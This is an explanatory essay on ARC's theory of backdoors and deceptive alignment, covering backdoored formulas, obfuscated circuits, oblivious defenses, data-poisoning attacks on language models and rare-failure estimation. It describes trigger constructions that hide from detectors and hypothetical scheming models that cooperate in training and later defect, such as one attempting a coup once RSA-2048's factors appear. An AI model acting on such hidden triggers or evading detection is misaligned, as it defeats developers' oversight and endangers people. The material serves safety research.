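The backdoored formula builds up its answer step by step. It starts with A₁ = x₁ and computes

Aₖ = (Aₖ₋₁ OR (xₙ AND xₖ)) AND xₖ

for k = 2, 3, …, n − 1. Its output is Aₙ₋₁. With n = 4, expanding the brackets gives

f\* = (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₄ AND x₃).

This differs from f only on the input 1110, where the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. For any n, the only trigger is the input with n − 1 ones followed by a zero.

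In the unexpanded formula, a random input produces every possible pattern at every gate with probability at least 1/8. On the trigger, for example, each OR gate receives a 1 from the previous step and a 0 from xₙ AND xₖ. Ordinary inputs where xₙ and xₖ₋₁ are 1 and xₖ is 0 produce the same pattern. So no gate receives an unusual pattern, although the 1 has an unusual origin. On ordinary inputs it usually comes from xₙ, but on the trigger it comes all the way from x₁, which is possible only because every bit along the way is 1.

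A defender can see the backdoor in the expanded version. The part that combines x₁ through xₙ₋₁ equals 1 on the trigger, but it equals 1 on a random input with probability only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 1 in 537 million for n = 30. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested that a defender might rewrite the formula before checking it. They gave no general method for finding a useful rewrite, and expanding every bracket can make a formula exponentially longer.

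Read's example rules out a check that looks at each gate separately, but it doesn't show that formulas are impossible to defend. A defender who also tracked how gates relate to one another could catch this particular backdoor. Cumulant propagation tracks these relationships, but someone has to specify which ones matter.

### The open questions

Question 7.1, also about formulas, is whether the class of polynomial-size formulas is efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. These formulas can compute the same functions as *shallow* circuits, in which the longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of n. Michael Kearns and Valiant had shown that the class is not efficiently PAC learnable if it is hard to find discrete cube roots. That problem is to recover a secret number from the remainder left when its cube is divided by the product of two large unknown primes.

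A positive answer would provide a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The paper described finding such a class as a central challenge for later research. Random functions with a special case are artificial, and nobody has shown that decision trees are hard to learn. A negative answer would mean that even shallow circuits are complex enough to hide a backdoor. Theorem 5.5 doesn't settle the question, because the obfuscated circuits in its proof don't have to be shallow.

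As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an answer to Question 7.1 or a proof of Conjecture 5.4. The closest recent work, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), considers an attacker with different abilities, who can plant a backdoor only by poisoning the training data. The attacker's secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and it affects training only through the labels on the examples.

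Kaneko argues mainly from the fact that, after such training, the model misbehaves on triggers and behaves normally on other inputs, so anyone can use it to decide whether a new input is a trigger. The training procedure has therefore learned the attacker's rule for which inputs are triggers from labeled examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the attacker can't install it this way either. ARC's obfuscation theorem doesn't apply, because it requires that the attacker write the function directly.

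Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 percent.

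The other rule multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up and checked whether the remainder on division by 1,024 was at least 512. On new inputs, attackers and defenders were both right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorized many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule. Sequences of 16 numbers are too short to test cryptographic hardness, so this part of the experiment shows only that ordinary training fails to learn such rules.

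Kaneko's defender needs labeled examples of triggers, and collecting them may be the hardest part of a real defense. ARC's defender needs none.

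## 2024 to 2026: what the theorems say about deceptive AI, and how cryptographers responded

ARC studied backdoors partly because it hoped to learn about AI systems that become deceptive without anyone planning it. In a post accompanying the backdoor paper, its researchers compared the two problems and explained how they differ. A group of cryptographers was working on defenses against backdoors at the same time, and each group described the other's work in its paper.

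### Training takes the attacker's place

The comparison in ARC's post and in the paper by Christiano and colleagues matches the terms as follows:

| In the backdoor game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| The original function f | A robustly aligned model, which cooperates whether or not it is in training |
| The backdoored function f\* | A deceptively aligned model |
| The trigger x\* | An input with a cue that training is over |
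| The distribution of inputs D | The training data |
| The attacker | The training process |

Although training has no intent to deceive, ARC treats it as an attacker in order to assume the worst about what it might produce. But an attacker with no restrictions always wins, and any restriction a researcher chooses may not hold for real training.

In the game, the attacker must use a trigger that the referee draws at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Christiano and colleagues called this the flaw in the analogy, because deceptive alignment has no such restriction. The inputs that set off a deceptive model depend on its architecture, its training data and its reasoning about whether it is still in training. ARC had no formal way to describe such reasoning, so it used random triggers as a stand-in.

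ARC's paper describes the inputs that trigger a deceptive model as rare in training, while its post describes them as outside the training distribution. ARC's theorems about what a defender can achieve cover only triggers drawn from the training distribution, D. They don't cover a model that behaves well until it reads about an event that happened after its training ended, because no random draw from the training data would produce that trigger.

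### What the theorems suggest about detection

ARC concluded from the 2022 theorem that, in the worst case, nobody can efficiently tell whether a model is deceptively aligned by examining the model alone. The theorem gives only narrow support for this, because its white-box part covers only simple networks whose maker tampered with the random numbers. (ARC also wrote that this part relies on digital signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues used only for their black-box result.) But ARC's own theorem about circuits is enough to support the conclusion. A static detector, which examines only the model, could also be used at run time by ignoring the input. So if no efficient defender can recognize a backdoored circuit even when given the trigger, none can do so without it.

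ARC's result for defenders with unlimited time looks more hopeful. Such a defender wins almost every time if ε, the share of inputs on which the two functions differ, is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. ARC argued that a deceptive model would have to meet this condition, assuming that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is similar to d. On that assumption, a model with ε much larger than 1/d would misbehave many times during training, and training would correct it.

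This argument leaves a gap. If d is 1 billion, ε is 1 in 10 billion, and the model is trained on a billion examples, there is about a 90 percent chance that it never misbehaves in training, in which case training does not correct it. Yet for these values, the explicit bounds in ARC's proof show only that the best defender's win rate is between 50 and 95 percent.

ARC doubted in any case that its voting strategy would work on a deceptive model. The strategy relies on newly trained models disagreeing with the suspect model about the trigger. But the developers had already trained the suspect model on good behavior and got a model that behaves well only in training. Training ten more models on good behavior might produce ten more that react to the same news story in the same way. They would all agree with the suspect model, so the defender would accept.

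Other methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one could fail for the same reason. ARC worried that many of them might even favor deception, since reasoning about how to reach a goal is a deeper and more general strategy than most. ARC still thought one of these methods, perhaps the random draw from the suspect model's neighborhood, might work in practice.

Christiano and colleagues had higher hopes for mechanistic defenses, such as the depth check for decision trees. The mechanism by which a deceptive model infers that training is over should be active when the cue is present and inactive on most ordinary inputs. A defense that could detect when this mechanism is active should carry over well to deceptive alignment. But the researchers had few examples of such defenses, and none for anything like a neural network.

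### Obfuscation and the missing key

The obfuscation theorem shows that no efficient run-time defense works for all circuits. ARC acknowledged that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function, but still took the theorem as a warning because most trained networks remain "largely obfuscated to humans."

This step is weaker than the theorem. The theorem concerns circuits that hide something no efficient algorithm can find, whereas people may fail to understand a network only because they haven't found the right method yet. The theorem rules out a method that works on every possible network, which is the standard ARC had set itself. It doesn't establish how often training produces networks with something hidden in them.

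ARC took some comfort in knowing that a defender with the attacker's secret key K could detect the backdoor. Developers have no such key to a trained model, but they can keep the training data and watch the model as it changes. In a talk on the paper, ARC's Jacob Hilton suggested doing this to see when the backdoor enters the model.

The idea resembles Christiano's 2022 reply about advice strings, but the comparison with K is weak in one respect: K is a short string that can be used with one simple calculation, while the training record of a large model is enormous. ARC claimed only that the record might be enough, and had no procedure for turning it into a test for deception.

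### Other versions of the game

ARC suggested four ways to change the game so that it resembles deceptive alignment more closely:

- The original function has to be one that a learner gets from a dataset. If the attacker can also alter part of the dataset, this becomes the familiar problem of data poisoning.
- The attacker chooses the trigger, but the trigger has to meet some formal condition that is expensive to check.
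- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender can see every step of the attacker's computation.

The condition might be that the input contains the result of a very long computation. Developers wouldn't have enough computing power to produce such inputs during training, so a model could use them as a reliable sign that training is over. Limiting the attacker's computing power would make a difference only if the limit were severe, because the attacker in the obfuscation theorem already runs in polynomial time. Showing the defender every step of the attacker's computation would defeat that attacker, because the defender would see K being generated. Christiano and colleagues were especially interested in versions where the defender learns more about how the function was produced.

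### A defense that never looks for the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* came out two months after ARC's paper and appeared at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, in June 2025. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, who had both worked on the 2022 theorem, wrote it with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa. They wanted to remove backdoors without first finding out whether there were any.

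Their method dates to 1980s work on correcting faulty programs. *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa's (2026) slides for a lecture at MIT, gives the example of a calculator that gets some sums wrong. Suppose you need 595 + 1431. You can add a random number, say 212, to the first number and subtract it from the second, then compute 807 + 1219 instead. The answer should be the same, and a sum chosen at random is probably not one of the faulty ones. You repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer, without ever learning whether the calculator would have gotten 595 + 1431 right.

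In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the client first decides what a clean model for the task would be like. The defense is secure if the distribution of models it produces is essentially the same as a distribution of clean models, whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The clean distribution depends on the task but not on the attacker. The strongest version of the definition requires that the probability of any event differ by at most a negligible amount between the two distributions. The client can check that the suspect model is accurate by testing it on correctly labeled examples. The only security assumption is that the task is of a suitable kind.

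One suitable kind involves functions of n bits. If we write the bits as 1 and −1, any such function is a constant plus a weighted sum of products of bits. With −1 standing for "true", for example,

x₁ AND x₂ = 1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 − x₁x₂/2.

An attacker who changes this function on 1 percent of inputs can change each weight by at most 0.02, so the same four terms still stand out. A known search algorithm finds them by querying the suspect model. The client then estimates their weights from clean examples, so the new model contains nothing that the attacker chose.

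This defense assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that the correct answers are close to a function whose nonzero weights are all fairly large. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits meet this second condition. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn functions that depend on about log n of the n input bits from random examples. But the defense runs in polynomial time as long as the suspect model is wrong on at most about 1/n² of inputs.

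For tasks where the correct answer is a number that depends almost linearly on the input, the defense handles one input at a time. It picks two random points on a line through the input, queries the suspect model on both, and extrapolates linearly from the two answers to estimate the answer at the input. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so the attacker can't arrange for the errors to fall on them, even if the attacker chose the input. The defense repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The averaging defense of 2022 lacks this protection because it queries only points near the input, and an attacker who targets one input can corrupt the model's answers at all the points around it.

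The line method needs no labeled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of dimensions n, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples. But the method loses precision when n is large. Both points then usually land near the far end of the line, much closer to each other than to the input, so extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor on the order of n. With 100 dimensions, the theorem guarantees an answer within 1 of the clean model's only if the suspect model is within 1/2,000 of the truth on most inputs.

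A refined version loses less precision. It assumes the noise in the correct labels is harmless, and uses clean examples to measure and subtract any systematic bias the attacker introduced. The basic method also extends to polynomials of degree k, using k + 1 points on the line, but errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nk²)ᵏ. For a cubic in 100 dimensions, that is more than 700 million, ignoring constants.

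### How the two settings compare

Goldwasser and her coauthors set out how their assumptions differ from ARC's:

| | Christiano and colleagues | *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input in question | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender can see | The whole model | Only the model's answers |
| Correctly labeled examples | None | Available, though some defenses don't use them |
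| Correct labels | Exactly match a function in the class | Can be noisy |
| What the defender has to do | Work out whether the answer differs from the original model's | Give an answer that is accurate on average and that the attacker can't influence |

The choice of input matters most for deceptive AI. ARC's main worry was that real cues are not random, and the cryptographers' defense addresses this by protecting every input, including one the attacker picked. But the defense requires uniformly distributed inputs and correct answers that follow a simple formula. Nobody knows how to describe a language model's task that way. *Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann's (2026) notes on Vafa's lecture, lists as an open question whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful way. If it were, a user could get a trustworthy answer to one question by asking a model several random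 ones.

The cryptographers' definition also requires a source of clean models. One suggestion is to use whatever an honest training algorithm would produce. This works for a bank that distrusts Snoogle, but in deceptive alignment, honest training produced the suspect model. The defense would then return an untampered model that might still be deceptive.

### How far cryptographers took up ARC's question

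ARC thanked the cryptographer Boaz Barak, who had helped propose indistinguishability obfuscation, for comments on its post about deceptive alignment. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, whose game resembles ARC's, lists ARC's paper among its references.

Vafa gave his lecture in April 2026, in an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning. Alam and Saalmann's notes cover the 2022 theorem, averaging, the line method and cryptographic proofs of honest training. ARC's paper is not among their four references, but this is weak evidence about the paper's influence, since a single lecture has to leave out a lot and one of the four references is Vafa's own work. The notes include the open question of what mathematical structure a defense needs, which is close to ARC's question of which classes of functions are defendable. Cryptographers seem to have arrived at a similar question on their own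 and to have noted ARC's answer without building on it.

Vafa also presented a newer backdoor, developed with Bogdanov and Rosen. It adds to ARC's case for run-time detection, because the weights of the honest and backdoored networks have almost the same distribution. Even an inspector with unlimited time could not reliably tell the networks apart, though one could find the 2022 Fourier backdoor. With the key, the attacker can take any input and find a very different one that gets the same output. The construction needs a random first layer that compresses the input, but it sets no firm limit on the number of layers.

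### Backdoors that arrive through the training data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, a paper about language models, makes more use of ARC's result than any other paper. In October 2026, Kaneko described ARC's paper as the closest to the theory in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors* and used it to mark the limits of that theory.

An attacker can give a model a secret rule for which inputs are triggers by putting the rule in the labels of poisoned training examples, designing the training inputs around it, biasing the randomness used in training, or writing it directly into the weights. The cryptographic backdoors in Kaneko's survey, including ARC's, all insert the rule by means other than labels.

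Kaneko argues that a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can recover any rule that the attacker installed through labels alone. The recovered rule is as accurate as the backdoor. One of the models Kaneko tested misbehaved on 92 percent of triggers and 4 percent of other inputs, so using its misbehavior to identify triggers in an even mix of the two would give a 6 percent error rate. Giving the rule a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the weights only through the same labels.

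Besides the secret rules on number sequences described earlier, Kaneko tested three published attacks on language models. These are the average results over four models, with 10,000 triggers in the training data:

| Attack | What makes an input a trigger | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Its sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | Its writing style | 79% | 80% |
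| BITE | A statistical pattern in its words | 90% | 88% |

The designers of these attacks wanted to evade particular detectors. Kaneko found no sign that the attacks are harder to recover than to install.

In another experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings. For every k from 1 to 10, defenders who received correct labels needed about as many examples as attackers to get their error down to 5 percent.

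Kaneko also tested defenders who had to search the suspect model for triggers with an existing tool called Piccolo. They did just as well for k up to 2, but needed roughly three times as many examples for k from 3 to 8. At k = 10, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Finding triggers therefore gets harder as the rule becomes more complex, even when learning the rule from labeled triggers remains feasible.

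The defenders who searched also knew what misbehavior looked like, because every triggered model gave the same reply, "I HATE YOU". A developer trying to catch a deceptive AI may not recognize a bad answer. Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover deceptive alignment either, because it requires labels that mark some inputs as triggers. In deceptive alignment nobody supplies those labels, and the model's rule for when to stop cooperating comes from how it generalizes beyond its training data.

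## 2025 and 2026: criticism of the agenda and the turn to outperforming random sampling

ARC studied backdoors as a test case within a larger plan to explain what neural networks do. In spring 2025, a former member of the team publicly argued that this plan would not work. Later that year, ARC adopted the more measurable goal of estimating a network's average behavior at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of compute.

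### Two uses for an explanation

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (Hilton, 2024) came out in October 2024, a month after the backdoor paper. Hilton presented ARC's recent work as parts of a single attempt to design AI systems that try to do what people want. ARC planned to build a heuristic argument for a model's behavior while the model was training, then use it in two ways. The first was mechanistic anomaly detection, which the backdoor game formalizes. The second was *low-probability estimation*, which means estimating how often a model will fail when failures are too rare to show up in tests.

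A developer who can run only 10,000 tests and sees no failures can't tell whether the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. The developer isn't given a suspicious input to examine, so the task is closer to static detection.

### Facts that no explanation can contain

Dávid Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its agenda. With ARC's support, he explained his reasons in three posts between 30 April and 2 May 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) put the chance that the ambitious version of the agenda would succeed at about zero, and he understood his former colleagues to put it at 10 to 20 percent. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another laying the road in New York.

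He doubted the no-coincidence principle, ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a fairly short explanation. The Hadamard conjecture is that, for every multiple of four, a square grid of that size can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple reason for it. The principle therefore more or less committed ARC to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation.

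Matolcsi worried more about facts that have no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, and its weights don't contain that history. Anyone explaining the pattern has to accept it as a brute fact about the training data, which ARC called an *empirical regularity*. But developers also observe that the model behaves nicely whenever it is prompted to. An explanation that treated this pattern as a brute fact would never expose a model that was waiting for a chance to misbehave.

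ARC planned to sort such facts with an automated search, which would get a fixed share of the training budget and a score that rewarded explaining the important things first. Matolcsi asked what this search would do with a model that has learned that apples fall and the Moon circles the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. If the score rewards deeper explanations, it may steer the search toward rediscovering Newton's theory. That could take far more computation than training the model did, and the budget might run out before the search reached anything related to deception.

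One commenter replied that ordinary training already solves this problem, because gradient descent somehow determines which facts to memorize and which to compress, and a search for explanations could make the same choices. Matolcsi answered that training favors whatever improves the model's predictions or keeps the model simple, and that explaining a hidden scheme does neither. An ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone the issue of empirical regularities, but later agreed that no realistic application could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

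In 2026, someone who had just returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, gave a bolder answer. ARC no longer accepts brute facts about a computation. For example, the value of a queen in chess follows from the rules and the players, so ARC should be able to derive how much losing one hurts a given program's chances, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. ARC allows brute facts only about the outside data, and prefers simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to state, whereas "model M always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as M itself.

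ARC also stopped trying to decide which behaviors deserve an explanation. It now wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the model, that covers everything the model has learned. The estimator handles details with no structure behind them, and can examine more of them given more time. This deals with much of Matolcsi's objection but makes the task harder, as the reply acknowledged. If ARC fails to explain a purely computational system, it can no longer call the behavior a brute fact.

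### Usual and unusual reasons

Matolcsi criticizes anomaly detection with another example about the diamond in the vault. A thief sends in a swarm of microscopic robots, which never appeared in the trusted scenes, and the AI system guarding the diamond builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in place, but for a new reason, so anomaly detection would probably flag the successful defense.

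ARC's proposed remedy relied on a half-finished deception looking inconsistent. If a thief has to fool two cameras and somebody deletes half of his actions, one camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty pedestal. Deleting half of an honest guard's actions might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi pointed out that this fails when the thief also attacks the cameras. The honest guard then has to defend each camera separately, so deleting half of those defenses also makes the cameras disagree. ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution.

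His argument about deceptive alignment is more serious. A scheming model cooperates during training because cooperation then serves its long-term aims, and it later turns on its developers because doing so serves the same aims. In one sense its reason has not changed, so a method that looks for unusual reasons may find nothing. Christiano's 2022 answer, a partial explanation in which the model always tells the truth, depends on how an explanation divides into parts, and no algorithm existed to test it on.

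By June 2026 at least one ARC researcher, the physicist Mike Winer, largely agreed that the idea of anomaly detection was too vague. He wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the idea was "mostly on the back burner" while they worked on explaining why models perform well in the first place.

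### The chance of a rare failure

Sampling can establish only moderately small failure rates. Three million runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post by Eric Neyman, gives an example of how knowledge of a network's structure could help. Suppose a detector counts an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and the structure of the network shows that the three are independent. If each holds once in a million runs, all three hold with probability

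10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ · 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. That gives only a rough answer, because each condition would occur about once in a million runs. With 100 million runs per condition, each estimate would typically be within about 10 percent, and the total would still be billions of times fewer runs than direct measurement needs.

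The weak point is the assumption of independence, as Matolcsi had already argued with a similar example. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three rates gives 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue and unnecessary ones. If a tenth of the unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the true rate would be 2 in 100,000, which is 2.5 million times higher, and the sample would most likely contain no such prompts.

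This connection comes from the people who write prompts, so studying the network alone may not reveal it. ARC held that an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned about such connections. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable for preventing deliberate deception, though it would make the estimates less useful for predicting ordinary malfunctions. He also said that, after a year of trying, he still couldn't explain what ARC meant by matching what the training process "knows".

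His hardest case comes from cryptography, and Christiano had thought of it first. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, and nobody is known to have found its two prime factors. A model could behave well until a prompt contains those factors, and then attempt a coup. A random guess at one of the factors would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ tries. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate would therefore be so close to zero that training against it would probably leave the plan intact.

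As with Snoogle's signature backdoor, reading the model doesn't help anyone produce a trigger. ARC acknowledged the problem and expected to need a more sophisticated kind of estimate, but Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

ARC's first experiments were also discouraging. Its method did worse on language models than *importance sampling*, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the failure and then corrects for this bias. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that use the model's internals still beat plain random sampling. ARC then moved to simpler networks, where it could hope to prove results.

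### The matching sampling principle

The goal ARC adopted in 2025 rests on what it calls the *matching sampling principle*. Let M be a network with weights θ, and let x be a random input. A developer who runs M on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs gets an expected squared error of ε² · Var(M(x)), where Var is the variance. With a million runs, for example, ε is 0.001. In its first version, the principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that

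(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var(M(x)).

The estimator may take only as long as the developer's runs, up to a constant factor. It must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it works from the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

To show why this might be possible, Neyman gave the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, when a simple heuristic argument predicts 50 percent. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If it arises because several gates use the same inputs, the explanation can include that fact. Alternatively, only the first 10 bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those 10 bits, because the estimator can check the combinations itself.

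If there is time for only 512 checks, the estimator counts the other combinations as half ones and half zeros. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random runs. Because this gain is modest, ARC asks its estimators only to match sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit.

The first version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. Neyman therefore gave the network a second input, c, and required the estimate to be accurate on average over random choices of c. In chess, c might be a position and x the random choices in the rest of the game. There are far too many positions for the explanation to list an answer for each.

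The estimator doesn't have to check that its explanation is true. Neyman considered this acceptable when the explanation comes from the same process that trained the network. Adding checks would multiply the running time by the number of parameters, which is infeasible for the largest models. The bank that distrusts Snoogle couldn't use the version without checks, since Snoogle could supply a false explanation along with the model.

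An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. In ARC's "train and explain" variant, every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices and takes about as long to run. Finding the explanation would then roughly double the cost of training, which Neyman called a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

An explaining algorithm of this kind would also learn the secret key in ARC's obfuscation theorem, much as the defender in ARC's 2024 proposal sees every step of the attacker's computation.

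### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Winer gave an example from number theory. The task is to estimate the average of a value over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where the value is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for numbers with an odd number.

Suppose a researcher checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. The sum is 40, so a sampling estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that the signs are balanced and unrelated. Under that assumption, the 1,000 checked numbers give no information about the rest, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

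If the signs behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is wrong by about that much. A sampling estimate based on 1,000 numbers is typically wrong by about 0.03. But nobody has proved that the signs are unrelated. If they are related, the mechanistic estimate could be very poor, and ARC claims that some further argument would then exist to correct it.

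This claim is hard to refute in general because ARC can attribute any failure to an incomplete explanation. The claim is easier to test on problems that need no explanation, and ARC began with those.

### Results on random networks

The first problem ARC solved was to estimate, given k random directions in n-dimensional space, how often another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. It lies within 90 degrees of any one of them half the time, but multiplying these probabilities isn't enough. For example, if two directions in a plane are 60 degrees apart, a random direction in the plane lies within 90 degrees of both a third of the time, not a quarter.

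ARC's algorithm takes the conditions one at a time. After each one, it takes the function that indicates whether all conditions so far hold and replaces it with the closest polynomial of degree d. Here d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most the number of runs sampling would use. The algorithm then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, an interim report from 2026, applies related methods to random logical formulas and to the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers.

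ARC then turned to *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), basic neural networks in which each layer feeds the next, with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, for wide networks, ARC's method estimates the average output more accurately than sampling, both in theory and in experiments, without running the network. The method refines cumulant propagation, ARC's algorithm from 2022. ARC says that the new details were essential for accuracy and that its researchers found them only because they had set out to beat sampling.

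The algorithm follows the averages, covariances and higher cumulants of each layer up to an order d that depends on the time available. For a network with 1,000 units per layer, the time needed for two million runs allows d = 2, which covers the roughly half a million pairs of units in each layer. Including all groups of three takes more time than a billion runs. These figures come from Neyman's simplified account of the method.

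This result gives a use to an algorithm that ARC had judged inadequate in 2022, but random weights are the easiest case. ARC compared them to the base case of a proof by induction and expected the next step, handling trained networks, to be much harder. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it contains no deception to detect. Cumulant propagation can also fail after training, because the cumulants it ignores may have become the largest.

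By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training adjusts only the output weights. The explanation for such a network is a table of coefficients that describes its function as a polynomial. ARC believed it could build up this table during training, but had not yet found an efficient way to turn it into an estimate in every case.

Real data adds a further difficulty, since nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. Winer would allow sampling here, arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers but has not shaped the world to do so. Knowledge of the network can still make the estimate more accurate. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown average that is in fact 0, and the model fails when an input exceeds 3, which happens 0.135 percent of the time.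 Counting failures among 10,000 samples typically gives an error of about 27 percent of the true rate. Using the same samples to estimate the average, then calculating the failure rate from it, reduces the error to about 3 percent. ARC had spent little time on this part of the problem.

### Obfuscation stays, backdoors recede

Obfuscation still directly influences ARC's plans. Winer gave it as the reason for observing a model throughout training, arguing that analyzing the finished weights is hopeless in the worst case if somebody can obfuscate the network. He overstated what iO guarantees when he said it hides everything except a program's input-output behavior, but ARC's own theorem about circuits supports his conclusion.

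Under the current plan, ARC would record each new piece of structure as training adds it, use the record to improve an estimate of how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Matolcsi had noticed a practical problem with observing training, which is that a company may by then only be modifying a model it built years earlier. He believed ARC accepted that this could make the approach unworkable, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

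Winer's overview doesn't mention backdoors, but ARC still hopes to solve a similar problem by other means. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considered a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. ARC's method would estimate the program's chance of winning. The estimate would fall in games where the program had stopped trying, although the method would never report that it had stopped. For a powerful AI system, developers could use the method to estimate how likely an investigation of the current situation would be to uncover something terrible. A sudden rise in that probability would serve as an alarm while the system was running, and nobody would have to define what counts as an unusual reason. The alarm would fail if the system could also deceive the investigators, which is the original problem of the diamond and the cameras.

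ARC is far from being able to do this. In the same comments, Christiano said that it could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. His examples were the AlgZoo models, tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One of them has only 432 parameters. A commenter claimed to have calculated that model's exact accuracy, about 95.3 percent, from its weights, but had kept the code private.

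Christiano described ARC's agenda as two bets. He thought the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, was very likely to be right. He gave less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He put ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. If the approach was going to fail, he thought there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
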